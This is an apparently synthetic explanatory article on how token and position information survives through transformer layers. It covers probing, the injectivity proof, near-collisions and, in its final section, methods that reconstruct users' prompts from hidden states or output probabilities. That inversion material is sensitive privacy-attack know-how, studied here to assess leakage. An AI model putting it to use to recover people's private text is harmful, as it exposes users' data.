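# How Information About Input Tokens and Their Positions Changes Through the Layers of a Transformer

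## What a hidden state holds and how recovery is measured

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network replaces each token in the text with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a stack of layers then changes the vectors step by step. Each vector initially represents the token at its own position, but by the last layer it has to support a prediction about a different token. Researchers have asked whether the vector from, say, the tenth layer is enough on its own to tell which token stood at that position, which tokens stood beside it, and how far into the text the position was.

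Published results seem to conflict. A proof shows that the hidden state still determines the whole input, but the accuracy of trained decoders falls with depth. Much of the conflict arises because papers use "recover" to refer to several different tests.

### From token to prediction

Each vocabulary item has its own row in a learned table, the embedding matrix, and the model starts by copying out the row for the token at hand. Call this vector h(0). Every layer l then adds two vectors to it, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out:

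h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here a(l) is the output of an attention sublayer and m(l) is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes h(l−1) + a(l) as its input. The running vector is usually called the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, has 12 layers. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions.

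Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads. Each head scores the current position against the others, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of linearly transformed copies of the other states. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix.

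In a causal language model, a mask sets the attention weight of every later position to zero. The state at position 5 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 5, and only the last position has access to the whole input. Masked language models such as BERT, which learn to restore hidden or replaced tokens, have no such attention mask. Models receive position information either through a vector added to the embedding or within the attention computation.

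Current models also normalise the state before each sublayer (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024). Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, the variant in Llama 2, leaves out the subtraction. The sublayer works on this rescaled copy, so the state's direction affects the result far more than its length does. After the last layer, the model normalises the state once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, the unembedding, to get one score per vocabulary item. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding is the transpose of the embedding matrix (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024).

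The final state is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added. This does not guarantee that information about the token survives, because the terms cannot be determined from the sum alone and a layer can add the negative of something already present. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the additive structure ensures that information survives across depth. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, make the more careful claim that information persists in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it, and they saw hints of deletion. Some MLP neurons had output weights pointing nearly opposite to their input weights. Some attention heads attended mainly to the current token and had weights that would write back a negated copy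 of it.

### Two jobs for one vector

A model might lose information about its own input because each hidden state has two roles, as Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) point out in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*. The model uses the state to make the prediction at that position and as a source of information for building the states at other positions.

The likely continuation of the token "Barack" is "Obama". To predict it, the final state at "Barack" needs a large component along the output vector for "Obama", but it doesn't need a component that identifies "Barack". If another token required exactly the same prediction, the two final states could be identical without making the prediction worse. Supplying information to later positions doesn't necessarily require the state to preserve the token's identity either. A later position may need only the information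 that this token was a name, or that the noun was singular. It can also get what it needs early. The attention sublayer in layer 5 reads the states that leave layer 4, and information that no higher layer needs can be discarded after that. After the last attention sublayer, no later position reads the state, so it only has to support the prediction.

Voita and colleagues connect this to the information bottleneck, a theory in which a good representation keeps as much information as possible about the output and as little as possible about the input. This explains why a model may drop the token but doesn't show that it must, because the ordinary training loss rewards good prediction and has no penalty for keeping the input. Limited room in the residual stream could be a stronger reason to drop it. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the first 25 layers of a 50-layer model contain about 100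 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. But they also found that token embeddings mostly occupy a relatively small fraction of those dimensions, leaving the rest free. In a masked language model, the correct output at a position is the token that belongs there, so its identity is also useful in the top layers.

### Four meanings of recovery

A token is recoverable in principle if the hidden state determines it, however much computation it takes to recover. The theorem that distinct prompts give distinct hidden states is a claim about recoverability in principle. The token is linearly decodable if a trained linear map can identify it from the hidden state. It dominates distances if hidden states of the same token are closer to one another than to those of other tokens, so that a nearest-neighbour search finds the right token. The model uses information about the token if changing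 that information in the hidden state changes the output.

A toy state with two coordinates, (x, y), is enough to distinguish these. Suppose two tokens, A and B, each occur in two contexts, giving four states.

| Where the token sits | States of A | States of B | Next layer computes | In principle | Linear | Distances | Used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small coordinate | (10, 1), (−10, 1) | (10, −1), (−10, −1) | x | yes | yes | no | no |
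| Sign of the product xy | (10, 1), (−10, −1) | (10, −1), (−10, 1) | sign of xy | yes | no | no | yes |
| Large coordinate | (10, 1), (10, −1) | (−10, 1), (−10, −1) | y | yes | yes | yes | no |

When the token is in the small coordinate, y, a linear map that returns y always identifies it, but the nearest neighbour of A's state (10, 1) is (10, −1), which belongs to B. When the token is in the product, xy, no straight line separates A from B, because A's two states and B's two states have the same midpoint, (0, 0). The best line classifies three of the four states correctly. A small MLP can separate them all by computing |x + 10y| − |x − 10y|, which equals 20 for both of A's states and −20 for both of B's. Four ReLU units are enough to compute this.

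Something similar to the large-coordinate case occurs in real models. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that one to five "rogue" dimensions accounted for the variation in similarity between hidden states, but that the models' behaviour did not depend mainly on these dimensions. They seemed to handle a few things, such as punctuation and position. Cosine similarity between raw states is therefore poor evidence of what a model uses in its computation.

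Some published measures combine two of the senses. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) counts a token as identifiable if a learned map sends its hidden state to a point closer to that token's input vector than to any other input vector in the same sentence. The main test sentences averaged 58 tokens, so a random guess would be right about once in 58 tries. Picking the token out of a whole vocabulary is much harder, so percentages from the two tests are not comparable.

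If a readout works at the input but fails at a later layer, the information may have been overwritten, diluted or re-encoded. In a two-dimensional example, token A starts at (4, 0) and token B at (−4, 0).

A layer overwrites information by adding a vector that cancels part of what the stream already holds. If the layer adds (−4, 3) to A and (4, 3) to B, both end at (0, 3) and no method can tell them apart. If the cancellation is slightly imperfect and leaves (0.01, 3) and (−0.01, 3), the token is still recoverable in principle, but a little noise would hide it.

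Dilution leaves the original component unchanged while the rest of the vector grows. For example, adding (0, 40) to the states (4, 0) and (−4, 0) gives (4, 40) and (−4, 40). The first coordinate still separates the tokens perfectly, but the cosine similarity between the states rises from −1 to 0.98. After RMSNorm, the token's component reaches the next sublayer about a tenth as large as before.

Re-encoding moves the information to other directions or into a non-linear form, such as the product in the table. If a layer adds (−4, 4) to A and (4, −4) to B, the states become (0, 4) and (0, −4). The old readout returns zero for both, but a new one fitted to the second coordinate distinguishes them without error. The layer wrote the negative of the old content, as in overwriting, so cancellation along the input direction does not by itself prove that information was lost.

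### Probes and what they can show

Researchers usually test linear decodability with a probe. They freeze the model, collect hidden states with a label for each, train a small classifier to predict the label, and report its accuracy on held-out examples. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, stresses that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the model. He also quotes early papers that took low accuracy to mean that the property was missing from the state. That inference fails for the product layout, where the token is fully present in the state but a linear probe gets at most three in four right.

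A larger probe would find it, and Belinkov reports the view that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information present. But a large probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same at every occurrence. Grammatical information doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model older than BERT, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points.

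*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task imitates language poorly, because the word "love" would always be a noun or always a verb, and the ideal solver would only memorise. The objection is fair for a study of grammar, but the reliance on memorising helps in a study of token identity, where the question is whether a probe can recognise the word. The control score is then a result in its own right. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy in Hewitt and Liang's figures gives control scores for a linear probe of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, compared with 75.7% on an untrained network that uses the same word vectors. A probe with a hidden layer scores 92.8% and 88.2% on the two ELMo layers. Word identity thus becomes harder to read with depth in ELMo, and Hewitt and Liang suggest this as a reason why real tags are also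 slightly easier to predict from the first layer. The drop matters more than the absolute levels, because a linear probe with 45 outputs has too little capacity to store an arbitrary tag for each of thousands of words.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer identified the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times chance, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly. Information can also stay decodable because nothing removed it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained recurrent sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. A probe still distinguished past from present with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for an encoder trained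 on mixed tenses. In a further comparison, they replaced the pretrained word vectors at the input with random ones, and probe accuracy for the same type of encoder fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, so most of the information about tense had come from the pretrained vectors.

Testing whether a model uses the information in a hidden state requires changing that state. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a series of linear probes on BERT's final states, deleting the directions each probe relied on before training the next, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from what was left. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, against 59.3% for guessing the most common label, yet deleting this information only changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%.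 Deleting coarse part-of-speech information reduced it from 94.1% to 61.9%, while deleting the same number of random directions reduced it only to 89.7%. Across the six properties they tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much word-prediction accuracy fell when the property was deleted.

A model may still use a property when deleting it from a hidden state has no effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) also found almost no effect, even when the deleted property was the answer to the task, and suggests that the method may leave redundant copies of the information in the state. An earlier layer may also have already used the information, a possibility that Elazar and colleagues raise for phrase boundaries.

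A model can also use information that a probe cannot easily decode. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count objects and copied hidden states from one image's run into another's. In the middle layers, copying the state of a single object could switch the predicted count to that of the source image, although linear probes decoded the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, the probes exceeded 90% accuracy, but copying the same states did not change the prediction. The evidence comes from one small vision model on synthetic images. The study also used only linear probes, so the middle-layer states may have held the count in a form that such probes cannot read well, like the product xy.

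## The proof that distinct prompts give distinct hidden states

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a causal language model gives different prompts different hidden states at the last position after the last layer. The last position is the only one whose state can depend on the whole prompt. Because no two prompts share this state, it determines every token and the order of the tokens, so the whole prompt can in principle be recovered from a single vector.

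The proof assumes that the vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite, so there are finitely many possible prompts. It also assumes that each component of the model is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. The GELU activation function is real-analytic, but ReLU is not because it has a kink at zero. The hidden state must have at least four dimensions, and every layer must have at least one attention head. The initial parameters must come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and training must consist of finitely many gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. The model in the proof also adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, as GPT-2 does.

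### Why training almost never produces a collision

Fix two different prompts, s and s′, and let θ stand for all the model's parameters. If r(s; θ) is the final state for prompt s, the squared distance between the two final states is

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

and the prompts collide when D(θ) = 0. Matrix products, exponentials and the model's other operations are real-analytic, and so is any finite chain of them, so D is real-analytic in θ. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, meaning a set with no volume. The function θ₁θ₂, for example, is zero only on the two axes of the plane, and a random draw from a Gaussian has zero probability of landing exactly on them.

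One parameter setting with D(θ) > 0 is enough to show that D is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, Nikolaou and colleagues set all attention and MLP weights to zero. The layers then add nothing, so the final state is just the input embedding, and giving the two last tokens different embeddings makes the final states differ. If the prompts have different lengths, different position vectors do the same. If the prompts have the same length and the same last token, they differ at some earlier position i. One attention head in the first layer can then make the last position attend almost entirely to position i and copy information about the token there. The printed construction misses one case. It gives the same embedding to the first prompt's token at i and to the shared last token, so it does not separate "a b" from "b b". Swapping the roles of the two prompts fixes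 this.

Each pair of prompts thus has a collision set of measure zero. There are finitely many pairs, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so a random initialisation lies outside all the collision sets with probability one.

Training could undo this if its updates moved many different starting points into a collision set. For instance, with the loss θ²/2 and a step size of 1, gradient descent moves every θ to θ − θ = 0 in a single step. To rule out this kind of collapse, Nikolaou and colleagues use the Jacobian determinant of the update, which measures how much a step expands or shrinks a small volume of parameter space. The determinant is also real-analytic, and it is positive when all parameters are zero, so it can be zero only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else, the step is locally invertible and cannot map a region with positive volume to a set with zero volume.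 The argument holds for any finite number of steps and any choice of training batches.

Developers usually train large models with the optimiser Adam rather than plain gradient descent. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to Adam and to the states after every layer. He assumes exact real-number arithmetic and leaves out gradient clipping and low-precision updates, which are both common in practice. On a computer, the parameters can take only finitely many values, and a finite set itself has measure zero, so strictly the theorem describes an idealised model and guarantees nothing about a stored one.

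The extended theorem leaves two possibilities for each layer. Either some pair of prompts collides under every parameter setting, or almost every setting is injective. The first can happen in a model with rotary encoding, which applies position by rotating queries and keys inside attention and adds nothing to the residual stream. Suppose such a model receives the prompts "a" and "a a" without the BOS token that many models place at the start of every input. All positions begin with the same vector, so their value vectors are also identical. Attention weights sum to one, so the weighted average equals that same value vector, however the rotations change the weights. The MLP then receives the same input at every position and produces the same output, so the last tokens of the two prompts have the same hidden state after every layer. Adding a BOS token prevents this collision because attention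 then averages different vectors, and the result depends on the weights.

The result also extends from the final state to the model's output. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) argue in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that, under the same conditions, two prompts have zero probability of producing identical output distributions. The softmax is not invertible, since adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, but two prompts would produce the same distribution only if their scores differed by the same constant for every token. In exact arithmetic, even the predictions retain information about the whole prompt, although a final state used only for prediction would not need to keep the input token.

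### The collision tests

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, the web corpus C4, the mixed text collection The Pile and Python code on GitHub, and compared the last-position states of all pairs, about 5 billion. They counted two states as a collision if the distance between them was below 10⁻⁶, and found none in GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4-mini or TinyStories-33M. The smallest distance between the states of any two prompts grew with depth, including in two larger models with weights compressed to 4 bits.

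| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini-instruct | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B, 4-bit weights) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (4-bit weights) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The order of magnitude is more reliable than the exact values, because the same paper gives the full-precision minimum for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B as 1.274 instead of 0.620 in a separate comparison of compressed models.

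Hidden states get longer in deeper layers, so larger distances between them do not mean that those layers separate prompts better. Von Strauss measured nearest-neighbour distances in Llama 3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts. The distances grew with depth but stayed roughly stable once he divided them by the average length of the states in each layer. He found no exact collisions in these models either, even though they ran in 16-bit precision. He also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked the closest 1% of nearest-neighbour distances in its last layer. Relative to the length of the states, this measure stayed at about 0.2 throughout training, with no sign of drift towards collisions.

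These searches cover a tiny part of the space. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts, and two texts drawn at random usually differ in many places. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions. They report comparing more than 343 billion pairs per model. Counting only pairs with the same beginning gives about that number for Gemma, whose vocabulary has about 262,000 tokens, but only about 13 billion for GPT-2. These pairs are the most relevant to token identity because they differ only in the current token.

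In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts, ran GPT-2 on the reconstructions, and compared the final states with the originals. When every token was right, the states matched to within rounding error, with a cumulative squared error of about 10⁻¹¹. When at least one token was wrong, the error by the end of the prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger, partly because a wrong token also changes the states at all later positions.

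### What follows for the current token at each depth

Suppose that the tokens before position t are fixed. In a causal model the states at those positions cannot depend on token t, so they are fixed too, at every layer. The only input to layer l at position t that can still vary is the state from the layer below, and the layer computes

h_t(l) = g_l(h_t(l−1))

where the weights and the earlier tokens determine the function g_l. If two candidate tokens led to the same state below layer l, they would lead to the same state above it. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. With x_t for the current token, x_<t for the tokens before it and I for mutual information, it reads

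I(x_t; h_t(l) | x_<t) ≤ I(x_t; h_t(l−1) | x_<t)

Information about the current token, given the earlier ones, therefore cannot increase with depth. Injectivity implies that it does not decrease either, because the final state determines the token, so the state after every earlier layer must too. If the earlier tokens leave four equally likely candidates, the state after every layer holds exactly two bits about which one occurred.

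The argument requires the earlier tokens to be fixed. Otherwise, if a layer erased "York" from its own position, a later layer could attend to "New" and make a good guess at the erased token, so information could seem to fall and then rise. The argument also fails for masked language models, where other positions can attend to the token, keep a copy and return it in a later layer. It does not apply to information about preceding tokens either, since attention can bring in more of it.

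When a probe for the current token loses accuracy with depth in a causal model, the token has therefore become harder to extract or its trace has become too small for the available precision. Overwriting can erase the token completely only with exceptional parameters, but it can leave a minute trace without contradicting the theorem, which sets no minimum distance between the hidden states of distinct prompts. Even a single number can encode pairs of whole numbers injectively. The value a + b√2 is different for every pair (a, b), but two values can be very close, such as 99 for (99, 0) and about 98.995 for (0, 70).

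Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, missing information is not the cause. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but it shows little about what a model has learned. The theorem also holds for a randomly initialised network, and it guarantees that the state determines every property of the prompt, including arbitrary labels that no model would use.

### Results that predict near-collisions

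Other theoretical work suggests that hidden states can become almost indistinguishable. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) studied networks made only of attention layers, without MLPs or the residual connections that add a layer's input to its output. In these networks, the states at all positions of a prompt converge to a single vector, so the matrix of states approaches rank one. This happens because attention replaces each state with a weighted average. As the states become more similar, so do their attention weights, which makes the next averages even closer. If R measures how far the states are from being identical, a layer with one head reduces it to at most cR³, where c depends on the weights. With c = 1, a value of 0.5 falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, about 0.002 after two and less than 10⁻⁸ after three.

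Residual connections prevent this collapse in practice because they let the input pass through all layers unchanged. Dong and colleagues show that infinitely many parameter settings keep R from shrinking at any depth, but they do not prove that every trained model avoids collapse. MLPs slow the convergence, and layer normalisation has no effect on it.

Rank collapse concerns different positions in one prompt, while injectivity compares different prompts at the last position. The two are connected under a causal mask because the state at the first position depends only on the first token. If all positions had the same state, the state at the last position would also depend only on the first token.

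Long prompts are a more practical concern for real models. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) compares a prompt with the same prompt with its last token repeated once more. It proves that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the prompt gets longer, provided that position information fades to zero with distance. The paper also reports a test in which Google's Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. The model began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits. It did much better when the zero came first and the question was about the first digit. A hint that the digit was not necessarily a one also improved the answers considerably, which suggests that the model could still recover information about the zero.

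Barbero and colleagues relate the difference between early and late tokens to over-squashing, a problem known from graph neural networks in which the output becomes insensitive to some inputs because their information has to pass through a bottleneck. At each layer of a causal model, information from a token can stay where it is or move to any later position. With five tokens and three layers, there are 15 routes from the first token to the last position, but only one from the last token, whose information has to stay where it is.

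A simple average shows how numerical precision affects this. Suppose an attention head gives equal weight to n ones and a single zero and outputs their mean, n/(n + 1). In exact arithmetic, every n gives a different mean. For n = 100 it is 0.99010 and for n = 101 it is 0.99020, a difference of about 0.0001. But bfloat16, which many language models use, has only eight significant binary digits, so its values just below 1 are 1/256, or about 0.004, apart. Both means round to 0.98828. From n = 511 onwards the mean rounds to 1, the same value it would have without the zero.

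The outcome depends on how the head encodes the digits. If it encoded the digit 0 as the value 1 and the digit 1 as the value 0, the two means would be 1/101 and 1/102, or about 0.0099 and 0.0098. In that range bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so the means would stay distinct. Once n reached a few hundred, however, the means for neighbouring counts would start to round to the same value.

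These results are consistent with the injectivity theorem. In the averaging example, the distance between neighbouring counts is 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is never zero but tends to zero as n grows. The theorem fixes a maximum length and uses exact arithmetic, so there is a smallest positive distance between the hidden states of distinct prompts. Barbero and colleagues let the length grow without limit, while Dong and colleagues remove components and let the depth grow.

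The collision tests do not refute the prediction for long prompts either, because they use natural texts, which rarely differ by just one extra copy of a repeated token. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between the hidden states of different prompts in GPT-2 levels off as prompts get longer, instead of shrinking. But GPT-2 has a separate vector for every position, so its position information does not have to fade with distance.

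Rounding cannot merge two states if it moves each by less than m/2, where m is the smallest distance between any two states. Rounding every coordinate to a grid with step δ moves a state with d coordinates by at most δ√d/2, so, as von Strauss shows, δ < m/√d is always safe. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 4,096 coordinates, the step has to be smaller than m/64. He rounded the model's stored states and found no collisions at 8 bits per coordinate but 1,713 colliding pairs at 4 bits, mostly in deep layers. Because he set the grid in each layer by that layer's largest coordinate, a few very large values would make the steps coarse for all the others. The collisions in deep layers may therefore reflect the scale of the states more than a loss of content. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions with 4-bit weights, but that is a milder test because it does not round the states themselves to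 4 bits.

Some sufficiently long prompts must share a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-8B, a state has 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, and specifying one token from the vocabulary of about 128,000 takes almost 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,860 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible states, and the model accepts prompts of up to about 128,000 tokens. But nearly all of these prompts are meaningless strings, and ordinary text carries far fewer than 17 bits per token, so the count does not imply that any two real documents share a state.

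## Reconstructing input text from hidden states

Under the injectivity theorem, a hidden state determines the prompt, but the theorem gives no practical way to compute it. Several groups have built methods for recovering the prompt, mostly to find out whether a company that stores or transmits hidden states is in effect handling its users' text. Some methods use the states at every position of one layer, which include a state for each token. Others have far less information, because they must recover every token from only the last position's state or the model's output probabilities.

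### Testing candidates one position at a time

SipIt, the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues published with their proof, needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of one layer. Because of the causal mask, the state at position t depends only on the tokens up to t, so once the earlier tokens are known, only token t remains to be found from that state.

Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model up to the chosen layer on the prompts "a", "b" and "c" and compares each result with the observed state at position 1. Only "a" matches, so SipIt accepts it as the first token. It then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c" and compares their states at position 2 with the observed one, and "a b" matches. This takes at most six checks, while trying every two-token prompt could take nine. In general, recovering a prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary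 of V items takes at most T × V checks instead of Vᵀ. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary, that is about a million checks instead of about 10⁹⁴.

The shortcut fails when only the last position's state is available, because the search then cannot confirm the first token before moving on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

In practice, SipIt needs far fewer checks than the maximum because it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered every token of 100 prompts, 10 of which were random strings. Each prompt had 20 tokens and took 28 seconds on average. Trying the candidates in random order also recovered every token but took about 140 times as long. SipIt also made no errors on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights. For ten-token prompts, it averaged 112 seconds on Mistral and 549 seconds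 on Llama, and it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

The running time rose only slightly from the first layer to the last. Checking a candidate at a deep layer takes more computation because the candidate has to pass through more layers, but Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that the search there takes fewer steps.

SipIt computes the hidden state for each candidate token and looks for a match with the observed state, rather than reading the token out of that state. It therefore works even if the token's information has been re-encoded or diluted, as long as the candidates' states stay far enough apart. Recovery is guaranteed if the error in the observed state is less than half the smallest distance between any two candidates' states. SipIt's success confirms that each token is recoverable in principle, given the earlier ones, but is not evidence that a probe could easily find it.

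### Gradient search with a single decision

Like SipIt, Słowikowski and Majewski reconstruct text from hidden states, using the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but they choose a token only at the end of each search. For each position, they take a vector in embedding space, which need not be the embedding of any token, and adjust it by gradient descent to find one from which the model, given the tokens already recovered, produces the observed state. They then rank the vocabulary by distance from this vector, test the nearest candidates in order and accept the first that reproduces the state. If none does, they take the nearest token.

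With up to 600 gradient steps and 100 candidates per position, the method exactly recovered 35% of ten-token prompts from C4 and 10% of those from Wikipedia. On C4, it recovered 66.9% with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski credit the last improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled, and in a separate test 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%. Ten thousand candidates are a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the most accurate setting is closer to an exhaustive search. On a shared set of 100 prompts, it reached 96% at 30.6 seconds per token, while SipIt reached 100% at 0.65 seconds.

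The errors fell mostly on common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to such tokens lying in a crowded region of the embedding matrix, where a small error in the vector is enough to select a neighbour. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of counts rather than error rates. Of 542 wrong tokens, 417 began with a space, but so do most GPT-2 tokens in ordinary English text. Very frequent words would also account for the most errors if every token were equally hard to recover. Either way, the errors come from the search rather than the hidden states, because SipIt recovered the shared prompts completely from the same layer.

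### Why recovery falls with depth in one method

*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) compares layers most directly. Its optimisation methods also use the model's weights and the states at every position, but they search for all the tokens at once and do not test candidates afterwards. The simpler method adjusts a full set of input embeddings until the model reproduces the observed states, then picks the token closest to each embedding. The other builds each embedding from a fixed set of perpendicular basis vectors and adjusts only their coefficients, which keeps the gradients smaller. By default, the search runs for up to 50,000 steps.

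They tested both on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, using the 32-layer chat version of Llama 2 7B. The F1 score in the table combines the share of recovered tokens that belong to the prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that the method recovered.

| Layer | Method | Prompts recovered exactly | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Direct | 52.6% | 88.2 |
| 8 | Direct | 6.1% | 87.9 |
| 8 | Basis vectors | 48.2% | 82.6 |
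| 16 | Basis vectors | 31.7% | 69.1 |
| 24 | Basis vectors | 27.4% | 75.3 |
| 32 | Basis vectors | 4.0% | 56.0 |

Dong and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. They say deep states contain fewer features of the input text, and they show that the optimisation becomes unstable. At layer 8, the gradients in the direct version reached about 10¹².

Their own figures suggest that the drop in recovery with depth comes mainly from the optimisation. Token F1 is higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, although the model computes the layer-24 states from the layer-16 states, so they cannot contain more information about the prompt. At the last layer, the optimisation recovered only 4.0% of the prompts exactly. An inverter that Morris and colleagues published in 2023 recovered 25.4% of the test prompts exactly using only the model's output scores, which the last layer's states determine. The older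 inverter had the advantage of having learned from similar prompts, so it could fill gaps with likely wording. Even so, the fall from 52.6% to 4.0% shows how much harder the search becomes with depth, and it cannot be used to estimate how much information the layers destroy.

Partial recovery can still expose most of a text. Dong and colleagues reconstructed a 4,112-token medical prompt from layer 16 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an F1 score of 86.9. They did not recover any of the long prompts in this part of the study exactly.

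### Trained inverters

An attacker without the weights can train a second network on pairs of texts and hidden states. Training takes a lot of compute, but the trained network can then reconstruct a new text from its hidden states without any search. Dong and colleagues trained one that reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of roughly 1,000 tokens. Such a network also learns what typical text looks like, so it may guess some of the correct words from context.

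In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) trained a 57-million-parameter inverter to recover input text from the hidden states at every position of layer 6 in GPT-2 Small. The inverter reproduced 94% of 32-token passages exactly and got 99.8% of individual tokens right. These figures are consistent if token errors are independent, since 0.998³² ≈ 0.94.

A similar inverter that received only the last position's state reproduced no passage exactly and got 7.8% of the tokens right, or about 2.5 out of 32. Most of this accuracy came from the state, since accuracy fell to about 1% when Bell added strong noise. The result is a lower limit on what the state contains. Accuracy rose from 5.5% with 100,000 training pairs to 7.8% with 500,000, so a larger training set might raise it further. SipIt needs the states at all positions, although Bell describes it as reconstructing a prompt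 from a single last-position state. No method described here recovers long passages exactly from one state.

Other inverters use only the model's outputs. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with the 2023 inverter of Morris and colleagues, which uses the probabilities for one next token. The 2023 inverter recovered 17% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, and a version tuned to the model recovered 23%.

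The new method begins by recovering the final hidden state from the probabilities, up to an unknown linear transformation. If h is the normalised final state and wᵢ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token i, the softmax gives

log pᵢ − log pⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · h

because the normalising constant cancels. Each difference between two log-probabilities is thus a linear equation in h. A state with D dimensions needs D independent equations, which the probabilities of D + 1 tokens can supply. For Llama 2 7B, D is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The attacker does not know the rows wᵢ, but they are the same for every prompt, so an inverter can learn to work with the transformed state. Nazir and colleagues sample 100 more tokens than D in practice, because some tokens have nearly dependent rows.

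The inverter takes as input one hidden state for each token the model generates after the prompt. With one step, it recovered 24.3% of the Llama 2 Chat prompts exactly. An inverter trained and tested on 16 steps recovered 40.5%, and one trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 recovered 51.1%. In exact arithmetic, the extra steps add no information, because the state at the first step already determines the prompt, by the injectivity theorem, and the prompt determines the whole continuation when the model always chooses its most probable token, as it did here. The extra steps improve recovery by making the same information easier to extract.

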